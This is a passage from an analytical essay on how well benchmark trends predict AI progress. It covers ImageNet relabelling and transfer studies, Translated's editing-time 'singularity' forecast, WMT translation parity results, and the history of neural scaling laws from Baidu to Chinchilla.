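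The old labels did not set a hard floor on error, however, because a system can learn the annotators' habits. When a photograph shows a desktop computer, a system that picked at random among the correct answers would match the official label 29.9% of the time, but one leading system matched it 71.1%. This raised its official score without making it better at recognizing what was in the picture. Each extra point on the old labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the systems in the study, and 0.51 among the stronger half.

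The largest model of Zhai and colleagues, ViT-G, beat an earlier Google model, BiT-L, by 2.9 percentage points on the old ImageNet labels but by only 0.3 on the new ones.

A forecaster would have struggled to allow for the floor that labelling problems put on measured error. Russakovsky and colleagues found wrong labels on only 5 of 1,500 photographs, or 0.3%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) put the share at about 12% in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, the most detailed relabelling so far, and judged that a third of the photographs had more than one correct label. Although the two teams used different samples and standards, the second estimate is about forty times the first.

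### New photographs of the same objects

Even with perfect labels, a test covers only the photographs chosen for it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original procedure to build a second test. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hired workers from the same platform to check them. Every system did worse, most by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best system's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% with one guess per photograph, and from 96% to 90% with five. The five-guess drop equals about five years of progress in the contest.

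The systems stayed in almost the same order, though, and their scores followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each one-point gain in accuracy on the old test came with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new one. If researchers had merely tuned their systems to the old photographs, later systems should have lost the most accuracy on the new ones, but they lost the least. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. Errors in the new labels may also have lowered accuracy, since Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 are wrong. The rate of progress therefore carried over to the new test, although accuracy on it was lower.

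For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues collected photographs with random backgrounds, object rotations and viewpoints, so that a system could not recognise a pan by the stove underneath it. Performance was 40% to 45% lower than on other benchmarks. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) points out that ObjectNet is also biased, because it consists of common indoor objects that people can easily move.

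Progress continued on ObjectNet after it had nearly stopped on the corrected ImageNet labels. BiT-L scored 58.7% and ViT-G 70.5%, a gain of almost 12 points between two models that were 0.3 points apart on the corrected labels. The plateau on the corrected labels was therefore a limit of that test rather than of machine vision.

The models also ranked differently on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on varied images and text from the internet, was five points behind ViT-G on ImageNet but about two points ahead on ObjectNet. Zhai and colleagues think CLIP was probably more robust because, unlike the others, it had no extra training on ImageNet before the ObjectNet test.

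### Transfer to other image tasks

Most practical uses of image recognition involve categories other than ImageNet's. Developers usually fine-tune a network trained on ImageNet by training it further on their own images. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested whether networks that do better on ImageNet are also better starting points. They adapted 16 networks to 12 other image collections, including food, birds, flowers, cars and textures. The correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its average accuracy on the new tasks was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect straight line. When they kept the networks fixed and trained only a simple classifier on their output, the correlation was 0.99.

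The second result held only when all the networks had trained on ImageNet with the same settings. Among publicly available versions, whose training settings differed, the correlation was low and could have been due to chance. Some of those settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point but changed transfer accuracy as much as switching from the worst network to the best. ImageNet training hardly helped on cars and aircraft. One network reached 93.3% on cars with it and 92.7% without it.

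Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, repeated the exercise on six collections that scientists, doctors and other users had assembled for practical purposes. Across 19 networks, from AlexNet to recent designs, better ImageNet scores generally went with better results. Among networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet, most of the benefit disappeared:

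| Task | Points gained per extra ImageNet point |
|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.29 |
| Animals in automatic wildlife photographs | 0.11 |
| Skin cancer | 0.05 |
| Disease in cassava leaves | 0.02 |
| Eye disease in people with diabetes | 0.01 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.00 |

A network that gained ten points on ImageNet would gain about three on proteins and a tenth of a point on eye disease. Satellite image scores had little room to rise because most networks already scored above 99%. Networks could still improve on eye disease. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with doctors, the best network that Fang and colleagues submitted to a public competition scored 0.896, and the winning entry scored 0.936. The winners used extra data, more varied training images and a combination of several networks.

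The two studies share an author, and their results are compatible. All 12 collections in the earlier study came from the web, like ImageNet, often through keyword searches on the same sites. The six in the later study came from microscopes, satellites, medical cameras and other sources outside the web. Fang and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the difference in results. The two groups were similar in size, and the number of categories did not account for the difference. When they ran their own procedure on one of the earlier collections, they again found a strong correlation.

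ImageNet accuracy was a good guide to accuracy on other web photographs and a poor guide to much else. Similarity to ImageNet only partly explains this. Accuracy improved most on microscope images of proteins, which look nothing like ImageNet, and barely improved on ordinary photographs of leaves. A developer could not have predicted from the images alone which tasks would benefit.

These results are a clear warning about step three, from test to real use. All of these tasks assign categories to still images, which is a much narrower range than "vision", let alone AI in general. Even in that narrow range, the gain on a task from each extra ImageNet point varied from nothing to more than a point.

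### Visual perception in multimodal models

Today's leading general models are multimodal, meaning that they accept images as well as text. Volkov and colleagues tested three of them on ImageNet with one guess per photograph, together with models made for image recognition:

| Model | Type | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | General | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | General | 71.0% | 77.0% |
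| Gemma 4 | General | 69.5% | 74.9% |
| SigLIP2-g | Matches images with text | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| EVA-02 | Specialist | 91.3% | 91.4% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from the first half of 2026, scores about 14 points below the specialist model EVA-02 on the corrected labels. The gap is 19 points on the original labels, partly because EVA-02 has learned the annotators' errors. About 4,150 of the photographs show a known object but have the wrong label, and the published accuracies imply that EVA-02 gave the same wrong label for at least a third of them.

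The specialists' lead also depends on how the photographs are framed. Gemma 4 is 16 points behind EVA-02 on whole photographs, but when Volkov and colleagues cut out each object and showed it alone, Gemma 4 scored 59.7% and EVA-02 58.0%. The general models' language ability helped them do unusually well on objects that a viewer can identify only by reading text in the picture. GPT-5.4 scored 87.3% on these.

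It is harder to say whether their vision lags behind their language. ImageNet accuracy has no counterpart in language, and a gap between a general model and a specialist is different from a gap between two abilities of one model. A comparison with people would be more useful, and the limited evidence favours the models. In an earlier study by the same group, trained annotators reviewed difficult photographs on which they had disagreed with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. About half the time, they accepted its answer or added it to their own.

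Vision in these models has a limit that text does not share. A multimodal model converts each image into vision tokens before its language part can use it. One version of the Qwen model turned a 560 by 560 pixel image into about 324 tokens, so each token represented nearly 1,000 pixels. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) found that recognition in three small open models depends on the average load per token, and that the error curve has breaks where this load becomes too high. When a model could use more tokens for larger images, the load stayed about the same and errors did not rise much. A model can therefore misread a crowded page because it has too few tokens for the image, even if it knows the language well.

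## Translation: editing time as a forecast of human-level AI

In 2022 the Rome-based company Translated, which sells human and machine translation, announced that it had measured how fast AI was approaching the "singularity", a loose term for the point at which machines become more intelligent than people. Its evidence was that professional translators were spending less and less time correcting machine translations. Unlike ImageNet scores, these figures came from paid work, so the forecast relied much less on the step from test to real use, though it still needed the other four steps.

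### Time to edit

The company's translators work in Matecat, an editing program that shows them a machine translation of each sentence to check and correct. The company divides the time they spend on a sentence by the number of words in the original, and calls the result "time to edit". This measure includes difficulties that a count of changed letters would not, such as a one-letter mistake that takes a minute to understand.

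Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* draws on 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers picked as the best by the company's software. According to TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023), editing took them about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and 2 seconds by the time Translated announced its findings.

A translator takes about 1 second per word to check a colleague's translation that needs no changes. The company defined the singularity as the point when checking a machine's translation takes no longer than that, and expected to reach it within several years. Its chief executive, Marco Trombetti, told TNW that this would happen within the decade for the ten biggest languages and text of average complexity, but might never happen for some rare languages.

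### From translation to AI in general

The company's press statement, Translated (2022), opens by saying that the company has measured the speed at which "we are approaching singularity in artificial intelligence". But its forecast is about "the singularity in translation", which is a claim about editing time.

The statement connects the two by saying that many AI researchers, none of whom it names, see solving translation as the closest thing to producing artificial general intelligence, because language requires an accurate model of reality. ModernMT's *The March Towards AI Singularity and Why It Matters*, a blog post for the company's translation product, calls translation "AI-complete", which usually means solving it would require solving AI as a whole. Trombetti called machine translation "a good predictor of what is coming next in AI".

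News coverage widened the claim. TNW gave the usual, broader definition of the singularity, although it also called Trombetti's definition questionable. PC Gamer's headline, *Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence*, went further. Trombetti was more careful in MultiLingual's *The approaching singularity*, where he spoke of a "language singularity" and conceded that the last stretch might take more years. The press statement also promised that machines "won't ever replace humans", which is hard to reconcile with a forecast of machines more intelligent than people.

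### Extending the line

A fall of 1.5 seconds in seven years is about 0.21 seconds a year. At that rate, editing time reaches 1 second around 2027 and zero around 2031. Nobody can check a translation in no time, so the line has to bend. Other curves pass through the same two points:

| Assumed curve | Seconds per word, 2026 | Seconds per word, 2031 | Reaches 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.14 | 0.07 | About 2027 |
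| Same percentage fall each year | 1.45 | 0.97 | About 2031 |
| Slowing towards a floor of 1 second | 1.59 | 1.31 | Never |

Between 2015 and 2022 these three curves are never more than 0.17 seconds apart. The company describes its data as "surprisingly linear", which favours the straight line up to 2022, but the straight line is also the only one that soon gives impossible values.

A value from 2025 or 2026 would help decide between them, but the company does not seem to have published one. Translated's *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft* still describes a linear decline lasting over a decade. In March 2026, OKDiario's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* gave 2 seconds as the current figure. The article was probably repeating the old number. If it was a new measurement, progress had stopped for more than three years.

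Translated has also changed how it measures progress. Its *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* charts progress towards "language singularity" in errors per thousand words rather than editing time. By 2022 editing time had fallen 60% of the way from 3.5 seconds to 1, but machine translations still contained about 50 errors per thousand words, compared with 10 after a top translator had corrected them. In the later assessment, panels of professionals judged 65% of sentences from Lara, the company's newer system, suitable for professional use, compared with between 54% and 58% for Google Translate, DeepL and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

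### Steady gains from exponentially growing resources

Translated had expected progress to slow as machines approached human quality. To explain why it had not, the company suggested that each unit of progress takes exponentially more resources than the last, and that the resources had grown exponentially too. It cited computing power that doubles every two years, a 6.2% annual rise in the amount of translated text, and a 44-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2019. OpenAI had measured that last figure on ImageNet, so the explanation relies partly on a rate from another domain.

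At these rates, computing power grew about elevenfold from 2015 to 2022. If efficiency improved another 44-fold in that time, effective computing power grew about 500-fold. If each tenfold increase in effective computing power removes the same amount of editing time, cutting another second would take about 63 times as much. That increase would take under five years if both trends continue, or 12 years if efficiency stops improving.

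The hypothesis is plausible, but the company did not plot editing time against resources to test it. Like Moore's line for speech, the editing-time trend eventually falls below zero if extended.

Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google had measured a real scaling curve of this kind in the 2007 paper *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*. They varied the amount of text used to train the part of an Arabic-to-English system that scores how good a sentence's English is, from 13 million words to about 2 trillion. Translation quality, measured by an automatic score called BLEU, was still rising at the largest size. Each doubling added about half a point with news text, but only about 0.15 points with general web text. At those rates, gaining one point takes about four times as much news text or 100 times as much web text.

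No one could have used this curve to predict when machine translation would reach human level either. BLEU counts how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation, so a good translation in different words scores badly, and no particular score corresponds to human quality.

### What else could shorten editing time

Editing time probably fell mainly because machine translation improved, but the slope may also reflect other changes. Translators chose their own engine. The data came first from Google's older statistical system, then from its neural one, and from 2018 increasingly from ModernMT, which learns from each translator's corrections. The company had expected editing time to drop suddenly with every new type of model. It thinks the trend stayed smooth because translators switched at different times. If so, the slope depends partly on how quickly they switched.

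Translators may also have become faster, or Matecat easier to use. The company replies that the time needed for perfect translations stayed stable. This is a useful control because faster checking would have shortened that time too, but practice or better editing shortcuts could still have made correcting faster.

Editing time could also fall because translators miss more errors, since they spend no time fixing mistakes they overlook. Colliander (2026), in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, reports experts' warnings that errors become harder to find as machine translations sound more natural. The company found no significant change in the error rate of finished translations, which is good evidence against this explanation as long as its reviewers do not overlook the same mistakes.

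The average also depends on which sentences were counted. The company included only translations into six major European languages, and excluded jobs for large customers and sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word. It mentions no adjustment for changes in subject matter, so a shift towards simpler texts could have lowered the average.

It also dropped every sentence that translators left unedited. As machines improve, more of the easy sentences disappear from the sample, so the trend may understate progress. The filter also creates a problem for the forecast, because the 1-second target comes from translations that need no edits, and those never enter the average. Correcting a sentence should take longer than just checking one, so the measured average should level off above 1 second.

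The company had a commercial interest in the result. It sells the systems whose progress it was measuring, and it predicted in its press statement that requests for professional translation would rise tenfold and demand for machine translation a hundredfold. Because it pays translators, it has good reason to measure their time accurately, but its reasons for calling the result a singularity are less convincing.

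### Microsoft's parity claim of 2018

ModernMT fairly complained that earlier claims of human-level translation often relied on a few hundred news sentences and raters who were not professional translators. The best-known dispute over such a claim began in March 2018, when a Microsoft team led by Hany Hassan announced that its system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual raters had scored individual sentences, and the team found no statistically significant difference between the system's scores and those of professional translators.

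Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then asked professional translators to choose between the machine and human versions. When the translators judged the accuracy of single sentences, they preferred the machine in 50% of cases and the human in 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they read whole articles, they preferred the human in 52% of cases and the machine in 37%. Some errors can't be seen in a single sentence, such as translating the same name two different ways in one article.

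Antonio Toral and colleagues found that half of the test's Chinese sentences had been translated from English. Such sentences tend to be simpler and easier to translate back. On text first written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's. Professional translators also saw a larger gap between human and machine than other raters did. As with telephone speech, whether the machine had reached parity depended on how carefully researchers measured human performance.

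### Machine translation in 2025 and 2026

The Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT, runs a yearly contest that now avoids most of these problems. Its texts originate in the source language, and raters see each passage in the context of its document. Many of the raters are professional translators. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, also selected harder texts than in earlier years. Raters marked errors and scored each passage from 0 to 100:

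| Translation | Human | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

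Human translations were in the top group for only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs, and in 10 of those it matched or beat the human translation.

Professionals made the human translations, but without the checking that a published book or a sworn document gets, so they were not the best that people can do. Raters often disagreed, and their scores for English to Chinese had a correlation of only 0.23. The Maasai result is not parity in any useful sense, since the human and machine translations both scored below 10 and the systems' output was often in Swahili. Literary texts got the highest scores of any type, perhaps because counting errors does not measure style, or because the organisers had too few stories to pick the hard ones.

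A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic scores for all but one of the language pairs, but human raters placed it lower. Its developers had used similar scores as a training signal, which may have raised its automatic scores more than the quality of its translations.

By 2026, purely human baselines had become hard to find. WMT (2026) encouraged its translators to start from machine output, and planned no human reference for many language pairs. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automatic judge gave human-edited machine translations an average rank of 1.3, ahead of every other entry, while translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The edited translations may have been better, since they were polished and the others were first drafts, or the judge may have overrated translations that stay close to the structure of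 the original. *REBEAL* (2026), which draws on several years of professional error annotations from WMT, has the subtitle "Human References Are No Longer the Best Translation, and Metrics Do Not Notice".

### Translation and general capability

The narrow version of Translated's forecast has held up fairly well. For several widely spoken languages, machine translations were as good as ordinary professional work by 2025, although WMT measured this with raters' scores, not editing time. The inference from translation to AI in general is much weaker.

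Shy-hunyuan-MT is a counterexample to the claim that translation is AI-complete, which would mean that any system that translates as well as a professional is also about as capable as a person at everything else. This small, specialised translation model beat the human translation from English into Russian by almost ten points in the WMT25 ratings. It did not even translate well into every language. On Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, it scored 1.7, while the human translation scored 92.6.

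Translating some sentences does require a model of reality. A translator may need to know how a machine works to tell which part "it" refers to. But such sentences are a minority in most texts, so a system can get many of them wrong and still have a low average editing time.

Trombetti's description of translation as a predictor has more support from the history of methods. Researchers introduced the transformer for translation in 2017, and it later became the basis of general language models. Those models then became some of the best translators, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show. Progress in translation has therefore been connected to progress in general language ability, but a score in one does not give the level of the other. Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, tested language models in 30 languages on translation, linguistic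 reasoning, summarising, open-ended writing and judging other models' answers. Results varied widely between these tasks, although all five involve language.

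## From four domains to a general scaling hypothesis

Moore, Fortner and Translated each reasoned from a single domain. In 2017 a team at Baidu measured scaling curves in four domains with one method, and by 2020 a few researchers, several of them at OpenAI, believed that the same pattern would hold in almost every domain. This belief, known as the scaling hypothesis, has shaped AI development more than any other inference of this kind.

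### Four domains, one method

Hestness and colleagues wanted to predict how much accuracy a developer gains from more data. In each domain, they took one of the best models of the time, shuffled its training data and drew subsets, each about twice as large as the last. The largest subset was 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. For each subset, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on a fixed set of test examples. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time.

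"Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" divides the learning curve into three regions. In the first, the model has too little data to do better than guessing, which on ImageNet lasted until it had about 25 photographs per category. In the second, error falls as a power law as the data grows. In the third, error reaches a floor that more data doesn't lower, though this was observed only on toy problems.

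| Domain | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Wrong first guesses | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 10 times |
| German-to-English translation | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Word prediction | Loss | −0.066 | 36,000 times |

All four domains had curves of the same shape, but they improved at very different rates.

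The last column is only a rough guide, because the measures differ. Halving a loss is a bigger change than it sounds, since a fall from 4 to 2 raises the typical probability of the right word from 2% to 14%. The scoring method also affects the exponent within a domain. When the image models had five guesses per photograph, the exponent was −0.488, and halving the error took only four times the data.

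Two of the exponents also involve extrapolation. The translation exponent is a projection of the curve's trend. Networks of a fixed size had exponents of −0.30 and −0.36, but their curves included a floor. For word prediction, the largest slice of data was 400 times the smallest, so the 36,000-fold increase needed to halve the loss lies far outside the measured range. The loss may never halve, since text also has a floor.

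Moore had hoped for a method that would alter the slope, but Hestness and colleagues found none within deep learning. In speech, two quite different network designs had almost the same exponent, and so did two in word prediction. Better designs moved the curve down without making it steeper. If that were always true, a domain that improves slowly would keep improving slowly. But their experiments did not include transformers, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with gains that grow with compute.

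### Amodei's inference from speech

Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined Baidu's speech group in late 2014 and worked on Deep Speech 2. He was new to the field and tried the obvious changes, each of which helped: more layers, more data and longer training. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he "didn't measure things precisely in those days" and at first thought the pattern might be peculiar to speech (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*, 2024).

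Ilya Sutskever, who went on to co-found OpenAI, helped change Amodei's mind. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* (2023), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei recalls Sutskever telling him, "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei took this to mean that networks in general improve if they have good data, enough capacity and numerically stable training. Between 2014 and 2017, he saw the same pattern in the video game Dota and in robotics.

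Many people considered robotics a counterexample. Amodei answered that robot data are scarce, but that the usual pattern appears within the data that exist. He may well be right about the shape of the curve, but that doesn't help predict when robots will become capable, which depends on when more data become available.

He concluded from GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, that language was the domain to scale. Text is plentiful, and predicting it well can require doing arithmetic or working out what a character in a story believes. GPT-1 could also learn many other tasks with a little extra training.

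He set out the general claim in an internal document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". As he described it to Patel in *Dario Amodei* (2026), clever techniques matter little compared with seven things: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two conditions that keep the calculations stable. He dates the document both to 2017 and to just after GPT-1 came out, but OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018.

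The condition about breadth changes the inference considerably. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of fiction, and Amodei says that doing better on such text did not carry over well to other tasks. Generalisation began with GPT-2, which was trained on a wide range of web pages. In his experience, then, a model had to train on varied material before it improved at many kinds of task.

His accounts differ on how sure he was. He told Fridman that he gained real conviction between 2014 and 2017, but in the 2026 interview with Patel he put his confidence in 2019 at about 50%. *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023) gives GPT-2's release in 2019 as the turning point. These are recollections by someone whose company depends on the hypothesis, so they are weak evidence of what he predicted at the time.

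He has acknowledged that GPT-3's ability to write simple Python programs surprised him, since only 0.1% to 1% of its training data was Python. He has also said that in 2020 he thought GPT-3 had captured much of the essence of language, and wondered whether further scaling was the best use of effort.

He was more surprised by how unevenly abilities developed. He had pictured intelligence as a scale on which all people sit close together, so he expected a model to pass through the human range quickly. By 2023 he thought models were near or above human level at writing a page without the letter E, yet they made foolish mistakes in simple proofs. He told Patel that "intelligence isn't a spectrum". He had correctly expected improvement in many domains, but he could not infer from this what level models would reach in each.

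### Language, images, video and mathematics

Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI began to measure the curves properly in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020). They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in each resource when the others were not in short supply, with exponents of −0.076 for parameters, −0.095 for data and −0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters therefore cut the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

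They also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and other text that differed from the training data. Loss on this text was higher by a roughly constant amount, and it fell as loss on text like the training data fell. This is evidence that progress carries over, but only from some English text to other English text.

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, extended the work to images, video, captioned pictures and computer-generated mathematics problems. They turned each kind of data into a sequence of tokens and trained transformers to predict the next one. A power law with a floor fitted every domain:

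| Domain | Exponent for compute | Compute needed to halve the loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 8 × 8 pixels | −0.19 | 38 times |
| Mathematics problems | −0.17 | 59 times |
| Video | −0.14 | 140 times |
| Photographs, 32 × 32 pixels | −0.10 | 1,000 times |
| Language | −0.048 | 1.9 million times |

The language figure comes from GPT-3 and has no floor subtracted, because even the largest models gave no usable estimate of one. This probably makes language look slower to improve than it is. The two rows for photographs are easier to compare, since they describe the same pictures at different resolutions. Halving the loss took 38 times as much compute at the lower resolution and 1,000 times as much at the higher one. A forecaster therefore cannot look up a single exponent for images, because the exponent depends on how researchers present the images to the model.

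In mathematics, Henighan and colleagues trained models on problems up to a certain difficulty, then tested them on harder ones. Larger models did better, but only because they had learned the training problems better. A large and a small model with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder problems.

### The Chinchilla correction

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

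Kaplan and colleagues knew that their formulas could not all hold forever. If training data grew as slowly as they recommended, the compute formula would eventually predict a lower loss than the data formula allowed. They put the crossing point at about 9 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there. Models improved well beyond that point, and today's largest training runs use more than 100 times that much compute. The crossing point depended on the slow growth in data, and developers soon abandoned that recommendation.

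The reason was a study at DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models and fitted the formula

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and E the floor. Compute is about 6ND, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more data. The lowest loss comes from making N grow as compute to the power b/(a + b), and D as compute to the power a/(a + b). If a and b are equal, both grow as the square root of compute. The fitted powers were 0.46 and 0.54, and two other methods gave almost exactly 0.5 for each.

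To test this, they trained a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, it scored more than 7 percentage points higher.

Under Kaplan's rule, model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. Over a tenfold increase in compute, the two rules differ by less than a factor of two in model size. Over a thousandfold increase, the model becomes 155 times as large under Kaplan's rule and 32 times as large under the other.

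Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the difference on how Kaplan's team had adjusted the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of it to Kaplan's team leaving out the parameters that represent the vocabulary. These make up a large share of a small model, and most of the team's models were small. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study under those conditions, their results came close to Kaplan's. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) started from a reproduction of Kaplan's method and found that counting the last layer's compute lowered the power to 0.70. Correcting the first phase of training, in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60.

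Other groups have since confirmed that parameters and data should grow roughly equally, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), although the best ratio of data to parameters depends on data quality. Kaplan and colleagues correctly predicted that loss would keep falling with scale, but they misjudged how to lower it with the least compute. The error was in the first of the five steps, extending the curve, and it persisted for two years because models built on the wrong advice were still improving.

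### The scaling hypothesis

After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern stated the general claim in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The strong version holds that once researchers have a suitable architecture, training ever larger networks will produce ever more sophisticated behaviour. The weak version, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, holds that researchers must still invent the right algorithms for each part of a mind and can then scale each part up.

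Gwern argues for the strong version on the grounds that people's writing depends on logic, causes and other minds, so a perfect predictor of text would need to handle all of these. A model learns the easy patterns first. Guessing characters at random gives a loss of 8 bits per character, and knowing which letters are common reduces this to about 5. Generated sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits, while people reach about 0.7. Confusing "he" with "she" adds less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice. The last small reductions in loss should therefore require the most understanding.

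Image models provide some support. Henighan and colleagues found that as models grew, they kept getting better at classifying ImageNet pictures after fine-tuning, even when their loss at predicting pixels had almost reached its floor.

But if tiny differences in loss can matter so much, it is hard to infer a model's abilities from its loss. Gwern raised this problem too. A model might lower its loss by absorbing more facts without learning to reason, or it might need more text than exists. Gwern knew of no one who had predicted GPT-3's abilities quantitatively, or who could say what a further fall in loss would bring.

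One calculation in the essay shows how easily this step goes wrong. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in natural-logarithm units. In natural-logarithm units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the actual fall was about 25%. The mistake understated the case for scaling. The essay also projected that a thousand times more compute would cut the loss by another 28%, which is much less than a halving but slightly more than the actual improvement that had impressed Gwern.

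The LessWrong forum post *larger language models may disappoint you* accepted that people would do wonderful things with bigger models, but predicted that the models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. Later progress in mathematics has proved the prediction about reasoning wrong, although that progress came from adding reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a goal, as well as from larger models.

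### Why power laws recur

If researchers knew why error follows a power law, they might be able to say where the trend will stop. Amodei suggests, in what he calls speculation, that the world contains a few common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones, and that larger networks learn more of the rare ones.

A simple version shows how this produces a power law. Suppose the k-th most common pattern accounts for a share of possible errors proportional to k^−(1+c). A model that has learned only the n most common patterns gets the rest wrong, so its error is the sum of their shares, which is roughly proportional to n^−c. If n grows in proportion to model size, error falls as a power law in model size with exponent −c. Learning ten times as many patterns halves the error if c = 0.3, but reduces it by only 11% if c = 0.05.

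Another theory, by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, relates the exponent to the number of independent ways in which the data vary. A model predicts a new case better when it has seen similar ones. If the data vary in only one way, doubling the number of examples halves the typical gap between neighbours. If they vary in ten ways, halving the gap takes 1,024 (2^10) times as many examples. Data that vary in more ways therefore have smaller exponents.

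Neither theory settles why these power laws appear. Barkeshli and colleagues found power laws in models trained on data with no long tail of this kind, so the tail cannot be the only cause. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it is unclear why language-model loss follows a power law, and notes that explanations for other error measures do not transfer easily to this loss.

Both theories make the exponent depend on the data, which would explain why scaling curves have the same shape across domains but different rates of improvement. A forecaster would therefore have to measure the rate in each new domain. The theories also give no reason to expect that a model that has learned one domain's patterns will also have learned another's.

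### How strong the induction was

Amodei told Fridman that "we have nothing but inductive inference" to suggest that scaling will continue. An induction is stronger when it rests on many independent cases chosen without regard to the result.

By the end of 2020, the Baidu and OpenAI studies covered about seven kinds of data: speech, translation, text, images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics. But these were not independent cases. Hestness and colleagues used the Deep Speech 2 model and its data for their speech curve, so it partly repeats what Amodei had already seen. Amodei was also an author of both OpenAI papers, and Heewoo Jun worked on both the Baidu study and the one by Henighan's team. All the OpenAI curves came from transformers that predict the next token.

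Henighan and colleagues were surprised to find that the best model size grew as compute to the power of about 0.7 in every domain, and called this nearly universal. Two years later, the Chinchilla study estimated the exponent for language at 0.5. The same group had measured the other domains in much the same way, which could have produced the same error in each, so the agreement between them was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

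The choice of domains was also biased, because Hestness and colleagues picked tasks with data sets large enough to remain useful after shrinking a hundredfold or more. This makes sense for measuring a curve, but it excludes domains where data are scarce, which is where a forecast from speech or text is most likely to fail.

The researchers reported several failures but kept some of them out of the fitted trends. Henighan and colleagues left two types of probability problem out of their mathematics curves because the models always did poorly on them. When the word-prediction curves at Baidu began to flatten, the team took it as a sign of poor settings and searched for better ones, which recovered much of the gap. That is reasonable engineering, but it means that only departures from the power law led to more work. None of this suggests that the power laws were an illusion, since Rosenfeld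 and colleagues, Zhai and colleagues, and others found similar curves independently.

The largest gap in the argument is the step from many scaling curves to one general system. Henighan and colleagues trained separate models for separate domains, and their video model could not do mathematics. Even if every domain followed a perfect power law, the result could still be a set of specialised systems, each with its own data and cost.

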